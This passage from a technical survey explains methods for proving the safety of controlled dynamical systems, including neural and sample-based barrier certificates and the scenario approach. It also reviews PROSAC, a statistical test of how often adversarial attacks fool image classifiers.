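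One way to check the drift condition is to use a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steeply a function can change. If the condition holds with some margin at one point of a cell, and the functions involved can't change enough within the cell to use up that margin, the condition holds throughout the cell. This requires only one calculation per cell, but a strong guarantee needs a steep certificate, which in turn needs tiny cells.

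Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, found a way to reduce the steepness. Their task is to prove that a system reaches a target before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ. The usual certificate V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1−ρ) on the unsafe set, and it falls on average at every step before the target. Dividing V by 1/(1−ρ) gives the scale used so far, with η = 1 − ρ and c = 0. For ρ = 0.999999, V must climb from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe set. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The drift condition for the network's output L becomes

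log E[exp(L(x(t+1))) | x(t) = x] < L(x).

In an example with ρ = 0.9999, the new check allows cells more than 60 times wider in every direction. The paper also computes tighter Lipschitz constants. The standard method multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer, although these maxima may belong to different neurons. The paper's method weights each neuron by its effect on later layers and uses the fact that a ReLU is half a linear function. For a network with two hidden neurons, this lowered the constant from 10 to 4.

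The controller and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On four tasks with two variables, the program proved success probabilities of 0.999999 in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Without the two improvements, it reached at most 0.999 on the easiest task and 0.8 on two others, and it failed on the fourth. Of the two tasks with three variables, one reached 0.999999 in under eight minutes, while the other, a planar robot, reached 0.9999 in about seven minutes but failed at 0.999999. In a preliminary test with four variables, 5 of 10 runs proved 0.9999 within 90 minutes.

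The theory assumes that the noise is bounded, so it does not directly cover gusts that follow a bell curve. The training loop adjusts the controller as well as the certificate, so an engineer who submits a controller may get back a proof for a modified one.

### Faster proofs for systems without noise

Two newer methods handle larger networks or more variables, but only for deterministic systems. These systems have no expectation to bound, so the methods prove that the system never fails under its model, rather than bounding the probability of failure.

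In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check neural networks that serve as control barrier functions, which help to choose a machine's control input. A control barrier function B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever it is nonnegative, some allowed input must keep its rate of change at or above −B(x). In continuous time this rate depends on the slope of B, so bounds on the network's output are not enough. They therefore extend linear bound propagation to the network's derivatives, bound the product of slope and velocity with linear functions, and split the cells where the result is inconclusive.

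They compared their program with dReal, an SMT solver, on identical networks. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the program needed 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and dReal needed 11 and 30 minutes. The program needed under two and a half minutes for a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out. The hardest case took 36 minutes and three million cells even though its network had only two layers of 64 neurons, so network size is a poor predictor of how long a proof takes.

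*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate proof by training the network on whole sets instead of individual points. One loss term computes a guaranteed lower bound on B over the entire unsafe set and is positive unless that bound is above zero. Another does the same for the initial set, where an upper bound on B must not be above zero. The last term requires B to strictly decrease on the barrier, where B = 0, as in Prajna's repaired theorem. Because the barrier moves whenever the weights change, the program encloses it again in each round by splitting the state space and discarding every part where B cannot be zero.

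Each term of the loss uses a guaranteed bound over a whole set, so a total loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine variables, running each ten times from random starting weights. Every run succeeded, with average times from half a second to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight variables, their program took one second. FOSSIL, which alternates between training and checking, took 48 seconds and succeeded in only 8 of 10 runs. On a system with two variables and an exponential term, FOSSIL was faster, taking 0.1 seconds against 19.

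The networks were very small, with at most ten neurons per layer, and the best design differed between systems. The simplest design failed in every run on the system with the exponential term. A loss that stays above zero does not show whether the system is safe, because the network may be too simple or the enclosures too loose. Extending the method to noisy systems would require a guaranteed bound on the expectation in every training round.

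### From the learned model to the real machine

The success probabilities of Badings and colleagues hold for the equations they assume. With a learned dynamics model, the equations themselves come from training, and the possible error is part of the problem. Suppose that the real system moves to f(x) + w and the model to f̂(x) + w, with the same noise. If the two predictions differ by at most e at every safe state and L is a Lipschitz constant of B, then

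E[B(f(x) + w)] ≤ E[B(f̂(x) + w)] + Le.

The drift condition therefore holds for the real system with c + Le in place of c, and the probability of failure within T steps is at most η + (c + Le)T. In the ReLU example L is 1, so a model error of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the bound over 20 steps. The same error would add more if the certificate were steeper.

The number e must bound the model's error at every safe state, and training does not supply such a bound. Mazouz and colleagues trained their double-pendulum model on 25,000 data points and reached a loss of 0.001 on test data. A low test loss does not rule out large errors at a few states or in regions with little data, and their proofs contain no term for model error. The data also came from simulators, so their guarantees would need another bound, on the error between simulator and machine, to apply to hardware.

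An analyst who has the true equations can compute a suitable e. Vertovec and colleagues, for example, replace a nonlinear transition with a linear one in each cell and add a guaranteed bound on the remainder. Without equations, the bound has to come from data and an assumption about the system, such as how fast its behaviour can change between recorded states. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) builds a model from a single recorded trajectory, which must be varied enough to determine the dynamics, and uses an SMT solver to check the neural certificate on that model. The solver again limits how large a problem the method can handle, and the paper suggests replacing it with a check based on random samples.

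## Finding a certificate from samples when the model is unknown

An analyst who has no equations for a machine can often still put it, or a simulator of it, into some state, run it for one step and record the next state. The analyst must then use these records in place of both the unknown transition and the unknown noise distribution. The usual method is the *scenario approach*, which replaces a constraint on infinitely many cases with the same constraint on random samples and bounds how often the solution fails on a new sample.

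### From infinitely many constraints to a few thousand

For a polynomial template, the search for a certificate is a *robust convex program*: minimise η + cT subject to the four barrier conditions at every state. "Robust" refers to the words "at every state". Without a model, the analyst cannot even write down the drift condition. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, turn this program into a finite one:

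1. Draw N states at random, for example uniformly from the state space.
2. Start the system many times from each of these states and record the next states.
3. In the drift condition, replace the expected next value of B by its average over the recorded next states, plus a margin δ for the error of that average.
4. Solve the program with the conditions imposed only at the N sampled states.

The *violation probability* of the solution is the probability that a new state, drawn in the same way, breaks at least one condition. Let d be the number of decision variables, which are the coefficients of B together with η, c and any other unknowns. The violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1−β over the drawn samples, if

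N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the formula gives about 4,800 states. Increasing the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹² raises the number only to about 7,500, but reducing the violation probability ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many states.

The reasoning behind the formula starts with a function B fixed before any samples are drawn. If B breaks the conditions on more than a share ε of the states, all N samples miss these states with probability at most (1−ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01, about 1,400 samples would bring this probability down to β = 10⁻⁶. But the program fits B to the samples, so they are not an independent test of it. In a convex program with d unknowns, at most d samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The others therefore work almost like an independent test, and the term d in the formula accounts for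 the samples that determine the solution.

For the worked example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), we use the template px² + r and 5,000 states drawn between −3 and 3, and assume that the averages are practically exact. The sampled unsafe state nearest the edge at |x| = 2 typically has |x| ≈ 2.0006, so the program returns a function slightly flatter than x²/4, with B(2) = 0.9994 instead of 1. The conditions fail in tiny intervals at the edges of the unsafe and initial sets and around zero, which together contain about 0.06 percent of the states. The formula guarantees only that this share is below 0.7 percent.

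### What the samples miss

A violation probability of 1 percent means that the drift condition fails at 1 percent of the states, since the analyst draws states uniformly. The probability that the system fails can be different, because it depends on how often the system visits those states. An interval of length 0.06 around zero contains 1 percent of the states between −3 and 3, yet in the long run the system in the worked example spends about 10 percent of its time there. If the drift condition fails in this interval, B may rise by more than c on every visit, and the bound η + cT no longer follows.

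A Lipschitz constant closes this gap. Suppose the state space is a cube in n variables with sides of length 1, and the slack in any condition changes by at most Ld when no variable changes by more than d. The analyst solves the sampled program with an extra margin of 0.1L in every condition. Each state lies in a small cube with sides of length 0.1, which contains a share 0.1ⁿ of all states. If the violation probability is below 0.1ⁿ, the states that violate the tightened conditions cannot fill this small cube. Every state is therefore within 0.1, in each variable, of a state where the conditions hold with the extra margin. The slack changes by at most 0.1L between the two states, so the original conditions hold everywhere.

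The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, so sampling has the same problem as the grid method. With two variables, a resolution of 0.1 needs ε = 0.01 and about 4,800 samples. With six variables, it needs ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 48 million. Halving the resolution to 0.05 multiplies that number by 64.

### A certificate for three rooms

Salamati and colleagues use the Lipschitz argument to get a full certificate from data. They fix the bound on the failure probability that they want to prove, then look for the function that satisfies the conditions at the samples with the largest margin. If this margin is larger than the most it can shrink between samples, the function is a certificate. With the chosen confidence over the sampled states and noise, the probability over future noise that the system reaches the unsafe set by step T is then at most the fixed bound,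 from every initial state.

In one of their examples, the temperatures in three rooms start between 17 and 18 °C and must stay below 29 °C for three steps of five minutes. They treated the model as unknown and drew 6 million combinations of temperatures with 400 noise draws each, or 2.4 billion transitions. The best quadratic B, scaled to be at most 1 on the initial set, was at least 14.9 on the unsafe set. It satisfied the conditions at the samples with a margin of 0.46, which could shrink by at most 0.39 between samples. This proves, with 99 percent confidence, that the temperatures stay below 29 °C with probability at least 0.80.

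The rooms are far safer than that. The air outside is at 10 °C and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, so warming by 11 degrees in a quarter of an hour would take noise hundreds of standard deviations from its mean. Salamati and colleagues attribute the looseness of the bound partly to the polynomial template and partly to the margin for unsampled states. They also extend the method to designing controllers, but the analyst must then sample control inputs as well as states. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and each input adds one.

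The 99 percent confidence also depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Salamati and colleagues estimated at 1.5 by fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes in the data. Such an estimate can be too low, and the stated confidence does not account for this risk. A guaranteed constant requires bounds on the unknown dynamics and also depends on the coefficients of B, which are not known until the program is solved. Salamati and colleagues therefore cap the coefficients in advance and raise the cap if the program finds no solution.

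Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, question another step, in which Salamati and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to justify the margin δ for the averages. The inequality limits the probability that an average is far from its expectation. It applies to one state and to a function B fixed before the samples are drawn, but the program picks B afterwards and relies on 6 million averages at once. If each average can be wrong with probability up to 0.005, the expected number of wrong averages can be as high as 30,000. The danger is small in practice in the three-room example, because the margin of 0.05 is about 14 standard deviations of each average, but the general theorem still needs a better argument for this step.

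### Guarantees for a single step

A *probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee* holds up to an error ε with confidence 1−β over the drawn samples. Wu and colleagues assume neither a model nor a Lipschitz constant, but their guarantee covers only one step. Their certificate h is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it, and from a safe state its next value must be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. A transition that satisfies this condition ends in the safe set.

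The simplest version uses one recorded transition per sampled state. The scenario bound limits the share of violating transitions, over random states and random noise together. If more than 5 percent of the states each had a failure probability above 5 percent, more than 0.25 percent of all transitions would violate the condition. If the bound is at most 0.25 percent, then with confidence 1−β over the recorded transitions, at least 95 percent of the safe states have at least a 95 percent probability, over the noise, of leading to a safe state after one step. For β = 10⁻⁶ and a system with two variables, this took 15,053 transitions and 0.2 seconds of computing.

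Drawing the noise several times per state gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 states and one draw each, Wu and colleagues could guarantee a one-step safety probability of 0.80 for 80 percent of the states, and with ten draws each, 0.96 for the same share. If a state has a failure probability of 4 percent, a single draw reveals a failure one time in 25, while ten draws reveal at least one about one time in three.

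In both versions, however, the certificate is unnecessary. The function that is zero on the whole safe set satisfies the conditions if every recorded next state is safe, and no function satisfies them otherwise. The search therefore succeeds exactly when no recorded transition leaves the safe set, which an analyst could check by counting. Because counting involves no fitted coefficients, about 5,500 transitions would support the same guarantee as the 15,053.

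The certificate matters more in a version that requires the condition to hold only on average, as the drift condition does. Starting from x, the system is safe after one step with probability at least 1 − B(x) − c, so the bound depends on the starting state. This version also works for systems that sometimes leave the safe set. On a predator-prey model in which some disturbances push the system out of that set, the two simpler versions failed, but this one gave useful bounds from 27,164 states with 631 draws each.

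Wu and colleagues emphasise that the sample size does not depend on the number of state variables, which is true for a fixed number of coefficients. But the sample sizes they report imply that the number of coefficients doubled with each added variable. The simplest version needed 15,053 transitions for two variables and 114,253 for seven, and the search with seven variables failed.

A guarantee of this kind does not extend to a longer horizon, because the system may pass through the 5 percent of states that have no guarantee. Even if it never entered one of those states, twenty steps at 0.95 each would guarantee an overall probability of only 0.36. Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at each step while the system runs, so it suits monitoring after deployment better than proof in advance.

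### A theorem that used its samples twice

Guarantees with one probability inside another are easy to get wrong. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) contains a theorem of this form, about most states and, for each of them, most moments in time. Its proof applies the scenario approach once to the states and once to the times, but uses the same sampled times in both. Wu and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2020 paper, explain that this invalidates the guarantee. The solution depends on the sampled times, so they cannot also test it independently.

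In the corrected proof, Markov's inequality and a fresh set of noise draws replace the second use of the samples. The fresh draws are only part of the argument, so nobody has to collect them. A given state's failure probability depends only on the system and the chosen certificate, not on these draws. If the proof shows with some positive probability over the draws that the failure probability is below 5 percent, then it is below 5 percent.

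Wu and colleagues raise a related concern about *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), which uses the same β for many separate estimates. If a hundred independent estimates each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is wrong. The analyst has to divide β among the estimates to keep the overall confidence.

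### Known dynamics, unknown noise

Engineers often know how a machine responds to a gust but not how likely each gust is. In that case only the noise needs sampling. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) record M gusts and require the certificate's condition to hold for each recorded gust at every state. Because the transition function is known, a sum-of-squares program can impose the condition on all states at once, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant to cover states between samples.

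The certificate h is at most zero outside the safe set, and for every recorded gust, its value at the next state must be at least a fixed fraction of its value at the current state. The safe states with h > 0 form the certified region. With confidence 1−β over the recorded gusts, from every starting state in this region, the system stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)ᵏ over future gusts. The scenario formula gives the number of gusts needed. For d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶, about 4,800 gusts give ε = 0.01 and a safety probability of at least 0.82 over 20 steps. Raising this bound to 0.99 takes about 95,000 gusts.

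The result extends to k steps because the confidence applies to all states at once. Wu and colleagues contrast this *uniform* guarantee with a *pointwise* one, in which the analyst first fixes a state and then has confidence 1−β in the statement about that state. A given set of recorded gusts may be misleading for some states and not for others, and a moving system may pass through the misleading ones because nobody can list its states in advance. Pointwise bounds therefore cannot simply be multiplied along a trajectory. Two other techniques in the paper, which allow more general certificates or a condition on averages, give only pointwise guarantees for one step.

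Requiring the condition for every recorded gust also makes the method very strict. In the worked example, a gust of size g that repeats at every step drives the state towards 10g. If the data contain a single gust above 0.2, repeating it would push the system past the edge at 2, so the certified region is empty for any choice of template. Gusts of that size are two standard deviations from the mean and make up almost 5 percent of all draws, so 4,800 recorded gusts will include many. The method would prove nothing about this system, even though the system almost never fails within 20 steps. A condition on averages would not have this problem, since it weights each gust by how often that gust occurs.

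*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, November 2026) removed the time limit for systems whose noise stays within a known range. Any guarantee without a time limit needs a region that the system never leaves, and the method starts from this region. The analyst can compute it from the dynamics and the range of the noise, without samples. The recorded gusts are used only to show that the system reaches the region.

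For this second part, h must grow by a fixed factor at every step outside the region. Since h has an upper limit, the system must reach the region within some number K of steps. With confidence 1−β over the recorded gusts, a system starting from any state where h exceeds a chosen threshold stays safe forever with probability at least (1−ε)ᴷ. For example, if h grows by 10 percent per step and can increase at most tenfold, K is 25, and ε = 0.001 gives a probability of 0.975. The guarantee holds only if real gusts stay within the assumed range, and no number of recorded gusts can prove that they always will.

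### Whole trajectories as samples

All the methods so far sample single steps and use the certificate to draw conclusions about longer runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, sample whole trajectories instead. They draw N starting states at random, run the system from each up to the horizon, and train a neural network to satisfy the barrier conditions along all N trajectories. Their systems have no noise, but the theory also covers noisy ones. With confidence 1−β over the N trajectories, a new trajectory drawn the same way violates the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε. A trajectory that satisfies the conditions is safe, so ε also bounds the probability of an unsafe run.

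The convex formula does not apply, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. Rickard and colleagues use a *compression set*, a subset of the trajectories from which the training program would have produced exactly the same network. In the convex case such a set has at most d members, so the analyst knows ε before drawing any data. For a neural network, the program records which trajectories influenced the result, and the analyst calculates ε from their number after training. A smaller set gives a smaller ε, and the number of state variables does not directly affect it.

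For an electric motor with two variables, an earlier method that samples states and uses Lipschitz constants needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes, while the trajectory method needed 1,000 trajectories and about a second. For a system with four variables, even 10¹⁹ sampled states gave the earlier method a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, while 1,000 trajectories gave ε = 0.02 with a confidence of 99.999 percent. However, the earlier method shows with 99 percent confidence that the motor is safe from every initial state, while the trajectory method shows with the same confidence only that at most 1 percent of new trajectories violate the conditions. Those violations could all come from one small group of initial states from which the motor always fails.

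An analyst who has recorded 1,000 trajectories can also skip the certificate and count the unsafe ones. Rickard and colleagues made this comparison themselves, with a confidence of 99.999 percent:

| System | Bound on ε with a certificate | Time | Bound on unsafe runs by counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, always safe | 0.044 | 2.1 h | 0.011 | 6 s |
| 8 variables, always safe | 0.019 | 0.3 s | 0.011 | 2 s |
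| 2 variables, sometimes unsafe | 0.387 | 9 h | 0.038 | 4 s |

Counting gave the tighter bound every time. In the last row, about 1.3 percent of trajectories were actually unsafe. The certificate's bound is much higher because the program had to discard many trajectories before the network could fit the rest, and every discarded trajectory enlarges the compression set. The certificate is therefore not worth computing for a risk estimate alone. It is useful because the function shows where in the state space the system approaches danger, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use it to design controllers.

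In continuous time, the Lipschitz constant is needed again, because a system recorded at separate moments may be unsafe in between. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, add a margin that grows with the time between recordings and with the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the certificate's slope. The margin covers gaps in time rather than in the state space, so the number of trajectories needed does not grow exponentially with the number of variables.

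Reinforcement learning also produces trajectories as data, because it trains a controller, or *policy*, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) checks a trained policy without a model or a list of unsafe states. The simulator reports a cost at every step, such as a penalty for coming too close to an obstacle, and a trajectory counts as unsafe if its accumulated cost exceeds a threshold. The certificate is a linear function of the state, and the states where it is nonnegative form the *barrier region*, which trajectories should not leave.

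The program searches for a region in which the sampled trajectories stay below the cost threshold. If all N trajectories must meet this limit, only a poor region may be left, so Singh and Easwaran remove k of them. With confidence 1−β over the sampled trajectories, the cost that a new trajectory of the policy accumulates in the barrier region is then below the threshold with probability at least 1−ε. Removing trajectories makes ε larger, which weakens the guarantee.

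This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the probability of entering an unsafe set. A trajectory may pass through a dangerous state and still count as safe if the total cost remains low. The total also includes only the costs of states inside the barrier region. The program favours regions that trajectories do not leave, but it does not enforce this as a constraint, so a policy could meet the guarantee and still cause harm outside the region.

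## PROSAC, a statistical test for classifiers under attack

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. *PROSAC* (Provably Safe Certification; Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of how often a given attack of this kind succeeds. Like the scenario approach, the test derives a guarantee from random samples, but it treats every image separately and bounds the share of images on which the attack works. It has no dynamics, horizon or barrier function, and it does not estimate the bound η + cT. Chum and Matas (2005), in *Matching with PROSAC*, use the same abbreviation for progressive sample consensus, an unrelated computer-vision method for fitting models to matched image points.

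### Adversarial risk

An attack changes an image within a *budget*, a limit on the size of the change. Measures of this size include the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An attack also has settings, written λ, such as how much it changes the image in each step.

The *adversarial risk* R(λ) is the probability that the classifier labels a random image correctly and then mislabels it after an attack with settings λ. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack causes it to mislabel 72 of those 800. The observed risk is 72 out of 1,000, or 7.2 percent, because the 200 images mislabeled before the attack are included in the total but don't count as successful attacks. Many attacks make random choices, such as the starting point, so the probability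 is over these choices as well as the image.

The defender cannot control which settings an attacker uses. PROSAC therefore aims to bound the largest R(λ) over all settings.

### The procedure

The user chooses two numbers. The threshold α is the largest risk the user will accept, and ζ is the largest acceptable probability of certifying a classifier whose risk is above α. Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, give the procedure and its proofs:

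1. Collect n labelled images, the *calibration set*, independently and from the same source as the images that the classifier will meet in use. None of them may come from the training data.
2. Assume that the classifier is unsafe, meaning that R(λ) > α for at least one λ. This assumption is the *null hypothesis*.
3. For each λ, attack all n images and count the successes.
4. Turn each count into a p-value p(λ).
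5. Certify the classifier if the largest of these p-values is at most ζ.

A *p-value* is a number computed from the data such that, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that it is at most u is no greater than u, for every u between 0 and 1. A small p-value is therefore unlikely if the hypothesis is true, so observing one is evidence against the hypothesis.

PROSAC uses the *Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value*, which it takes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. If the attack succeeds on k of the n images and r = k/n, the p-value is the smaller of

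- exp(−n·h(min(r, α), α)), where h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−b)),
- e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k), where e ≈ 2.718 and Bin(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

The first expression comes from an inequality by Hoeffding. It equals 1 when the observed risk reaches α and shrinks exponentially as the risk falls below α. The second comes from an inequality by Bentkus, which compares the data with coin tosses. The factor e in this expression makes it valid for averages of any quantities between 0 and 1, not only for counts. Alvarez (2024) shows in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables* that neither expression is always smaller.

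The smaller of the two p-values is valid here, even when chosen after seeing the data, because both increase with the same count k. Each is at most u when k is below some cut-off, so the smaller is at most u exactly when k is below the higher cut-off. The inequality that gives the higher cut-off already limits the probability of this event to u. Choosing the smaller of two p-values after seeing the data is usually invalid, because it gives two chances of getting a low value by luck.

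### The pass mark

Liu and colleagues use n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. With 80 successful attacks, the Hoeffding expression is 0.094 and the Bentkus expression is 0.048, so the p-value is 0.048 and the classifier passes. With 81 successes, the p-value is 0.063 and the classifier fails. Because the p-value grows with the number of successes, the procedure amounts to certifying the classifier if no setting of the attack succeeds on more than 80 of the 1,000 images.

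The pass mark depends on the p-value used. The p-value that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends as the easiest choice gives a much stricter pass mark.

| p-value | Largest number of successes that passes |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding, exp(−2n(α − r)²) | 61 |
| Hoeffding expression above | 77 |
| Alvarez's alternative | 78 |
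| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 80 |
| Exact binomial, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) | 84 |

The exact binomial p-value has no factor e. It is valid whenever the analyst runs the attack once per image, because each run then either succeeds or fails and the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. PROSAC could therefore use it in most cases and certify more safe classifiers at the same ζ. The more general p-value is needed only if the analyst averages several runs on each image, so that an image can count as a fraction of a success, such as 0.3.

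The pass mark of 8 percent is below the threshold of 10 percent because the sample is small. A classifier with a true risk just above 10 percent passes about 1.8 percent of the time, well below the permitted 5 percent. But a classifier with a true risk of 9 percent, which is safe by the chosen standard, passes only about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true risk of 8 percent passes about 53 percent of the time. With 10,000 images, a classifier could pass with an observed risk of 9.4 percent.

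### Why the largest p-value is enough

If the classifier is unsafe, at least one setting λ₀ has R(λ₀) > α. PROSAC certifies the classifier only if every p-value, including p(λ₀), is at most ζ. But p(λ₀) is at most ζ with probability at most ζ, by the definition of a p-value. PROSAC therefore certifies an unsafe classifier with probability at most ζ, so the largest p-value is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that some setting is unsafe.

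The argument works for any number of settings and allows the p-values to depend on each other, as they do here because they all come from the same images. Liu and colleagues make a small error in their printed proof by applying the inequality for p(λ₀) at every λ, including those with a risk below α, where it need not hold. The proof requires the inequality at only one unsafe setting, so the result still holds.

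Unlike PROSAC, *Learn then Test* looks for at least one configuration of a model that keeps the risk low. With many candidates, one may appear to do so by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the error limit among the candidates, as with β in the previous section. PROSAC needs no such correction because the classifier passes only if every setting passes, so a lucky result for one setting is not enough.

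### Searching for the strongest attack

Each p-value requires an attack on the whole calibration set, which is slow for large classifiers. PROSAC therefore tries only some of the settings and chooses them with *GP-UCB* (Gaussian process upper confidence bound). A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the p-values found so far to predict the p-value at every untried setting and measure the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round, GP-UCB tries the setting where the predicted p-value plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. The setting with the most successes has the highest p-value, so GP-UCB searches for the strongest version of the attack.

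After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the p-values from all rounds, not the largest, so a failure can go unnoticed. If 49 settings give a p-value of 0 and one gives 1, the average is 0.02, which is below 0.05 even though the search has found a setting that defeats the classifier.

Liu and colleagues correct for this by comparing the average with a stricter threshold,

ζ′ = ζ − E − δ,

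where δ is the probability that the search goes wrong and E bounds how far the average may lie below the true maximum. Their formula for E is

E = O( B·√(γ/T) + √(γ(γ + ln(1/δ))/T) ).

Here B limits how sharply the p-value can vary between settings, and γ measures how much T trials can reveal about the whole range. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The paper gives no value for B, γ or the constant, so nobody can compute ζ′ from it. It states only that ζ′ is positive if T is large enough.

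A rough calculation suggests T would have to be very large. Suppose the missing constant and γ are both 1, δ is 0.01, and the term with B is zero. With the 50 rounds used in the experiments, E is then 0.33, so ζ′ is negative and no classifier can pass. Under the same assumptions, E falls to 0.04 only after about 3,500 rounds, and in practice γ grows with T. To get a guarantee without unknown constants, a user can fix a finite list of settings in advance and try them all. The result then holds for the settings on the list.

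### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested twelve classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Three were ResNets, which process an image through many layers of small filters, and three were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. Three more were ViTs from CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. The last three were ResNets trained on attacked images to resist attacks, a method called *adversarial training*.

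The experiments used three attacks. AutoAttack is a *white-box* attack, which uses the classifier's weights to find the most damaging change. SquareAttack and the natural evolution strategy (NES) attack are *black-box* attacks, which use only the classifier's outputs. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack and SquareAttack with both norms and NES with the ℓ₂ norm, which makes five attack settings. They used the default parameters for AutoAttack and SquareAttack, so only NES required the search. NES has two free parameters, one for estimating how the output responds to changes and one for the size of each step.

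For a ResNet-50 under NES, the p-value rose quickly with the budget:

| ℓ₂ budget | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 0.16 | 0.029 |
| 0.17 | 0.134 |
| 0.18 | 0.346 |

With the uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the classifier would pass at 0.16 and fail at 0.17. By the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, these two p-values correspond to about 78 and 84 successful attacks, a difference of six images in a thousand. Liu and colleagues list the same five values for a dense grid as for GP-UCB. The GP-UCB search therefore seems to have missed nothing in this case, although an exact match is odd for an algorithm that is supposed to return an average.

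Some of the findings confirm earlier work. All classifiers were more vulnerable to AutoAttack than to SquareAttack, as expected, since AutoAttack has access to the weights. Adversarial training helped against both. The CLIP models were more vulnerable than ViTs trained directly on labelled images, even though they were trained on more data.

The findings on size and architecture are less clear. The two larger ViTs withstood larger budgets than the smallest ViT and did better than every ResNet without adversarial training. But under AutoAttack with the ℓ₂ norm, the smallest ViT passed only up to a budget of about 0.022, while the smallest ResNet passed up to about 0.027. At 0.026, the smallest ResNet passed and the two larger ResNets failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that size matters for ViTs but hardly at all for ResNets. The abstract of the 2025 version, which names a different set of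 attacks, states more broadly that large models are generally more robust. With only three sizes tested per architecture, these results do not establish a general rule.

### What a certified classifier has shown

PROSAC's theorem covers one attack method with one norm and one budget, under every setting of that method. This is much narrower than the guarantee of safety "across all possible attack scenarios" that the lead author, Chen Feng, describes in AIhub's interview *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025). Liu and colleagues say they fix the budget because no classifier could withstand an attacker who may change an image without limit.

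Liu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the attack. The ResNet-50 that withstood NES at a budget of 0.16, by the uncorrected threshold, failed against AutoAttack at 0.026. An engineer who tested only NES could have certified the classifier at about six times the budget at which AutoAttack defeats it. Liu and colleagues also call PROSAC suitable for meeting the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their performance. A pass is useful evidence of such resistance, but real attackers can choose a method that the engineer did not test.

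PROSAC's definition of risk also leaves out mistakes that a classifier makes without an attack. A classifier that is always wrong has a risk of zero, because it has no correct answers for an attack to change. One that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right about once in 1,000 images, so its risk is at most 0.1 percent and it will almost certainly pass. The same effect can distort comparisons between real models. If attacks lower one classifier's accuracy from 85 to 77 percent and another's from 50 to 42 percent, both have a risk of 8 percent, but the second is wrong on more than half of the attacked images. A report of PROSAC's result should therefore include the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. One could instead count every wrong answer under attack, but then a classifier that mislabels more than a tenth of unaltered images could never meet α = 0.10.

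The number ζ, like β in the scenario approach, concerns the random sample: it limits the probability of drawing one that makes the test certify an unsafe classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't support the reading Liu and colleagues give when they say that, loosely speaking, a certified classifier has a risk below α with probability higher than 1−ζ. Suppose 100 developers submit classifiers, 90 with a risk just above 10 percent and ten with a risk of 8 percent. At the pass rates above, about 1.6 of the unsafe classifiers and 5.3 of the safe ones pass. Nearly a quarter of the certified classifiers are then unsafe, even though the test meets its guarantee. The formal definition of "(α, ζ)-safe" has a related flaw. It requires only that the test rarely certifies unsafe classifiers, which is a property of the test, so even an unsafe classifier satisfies it.

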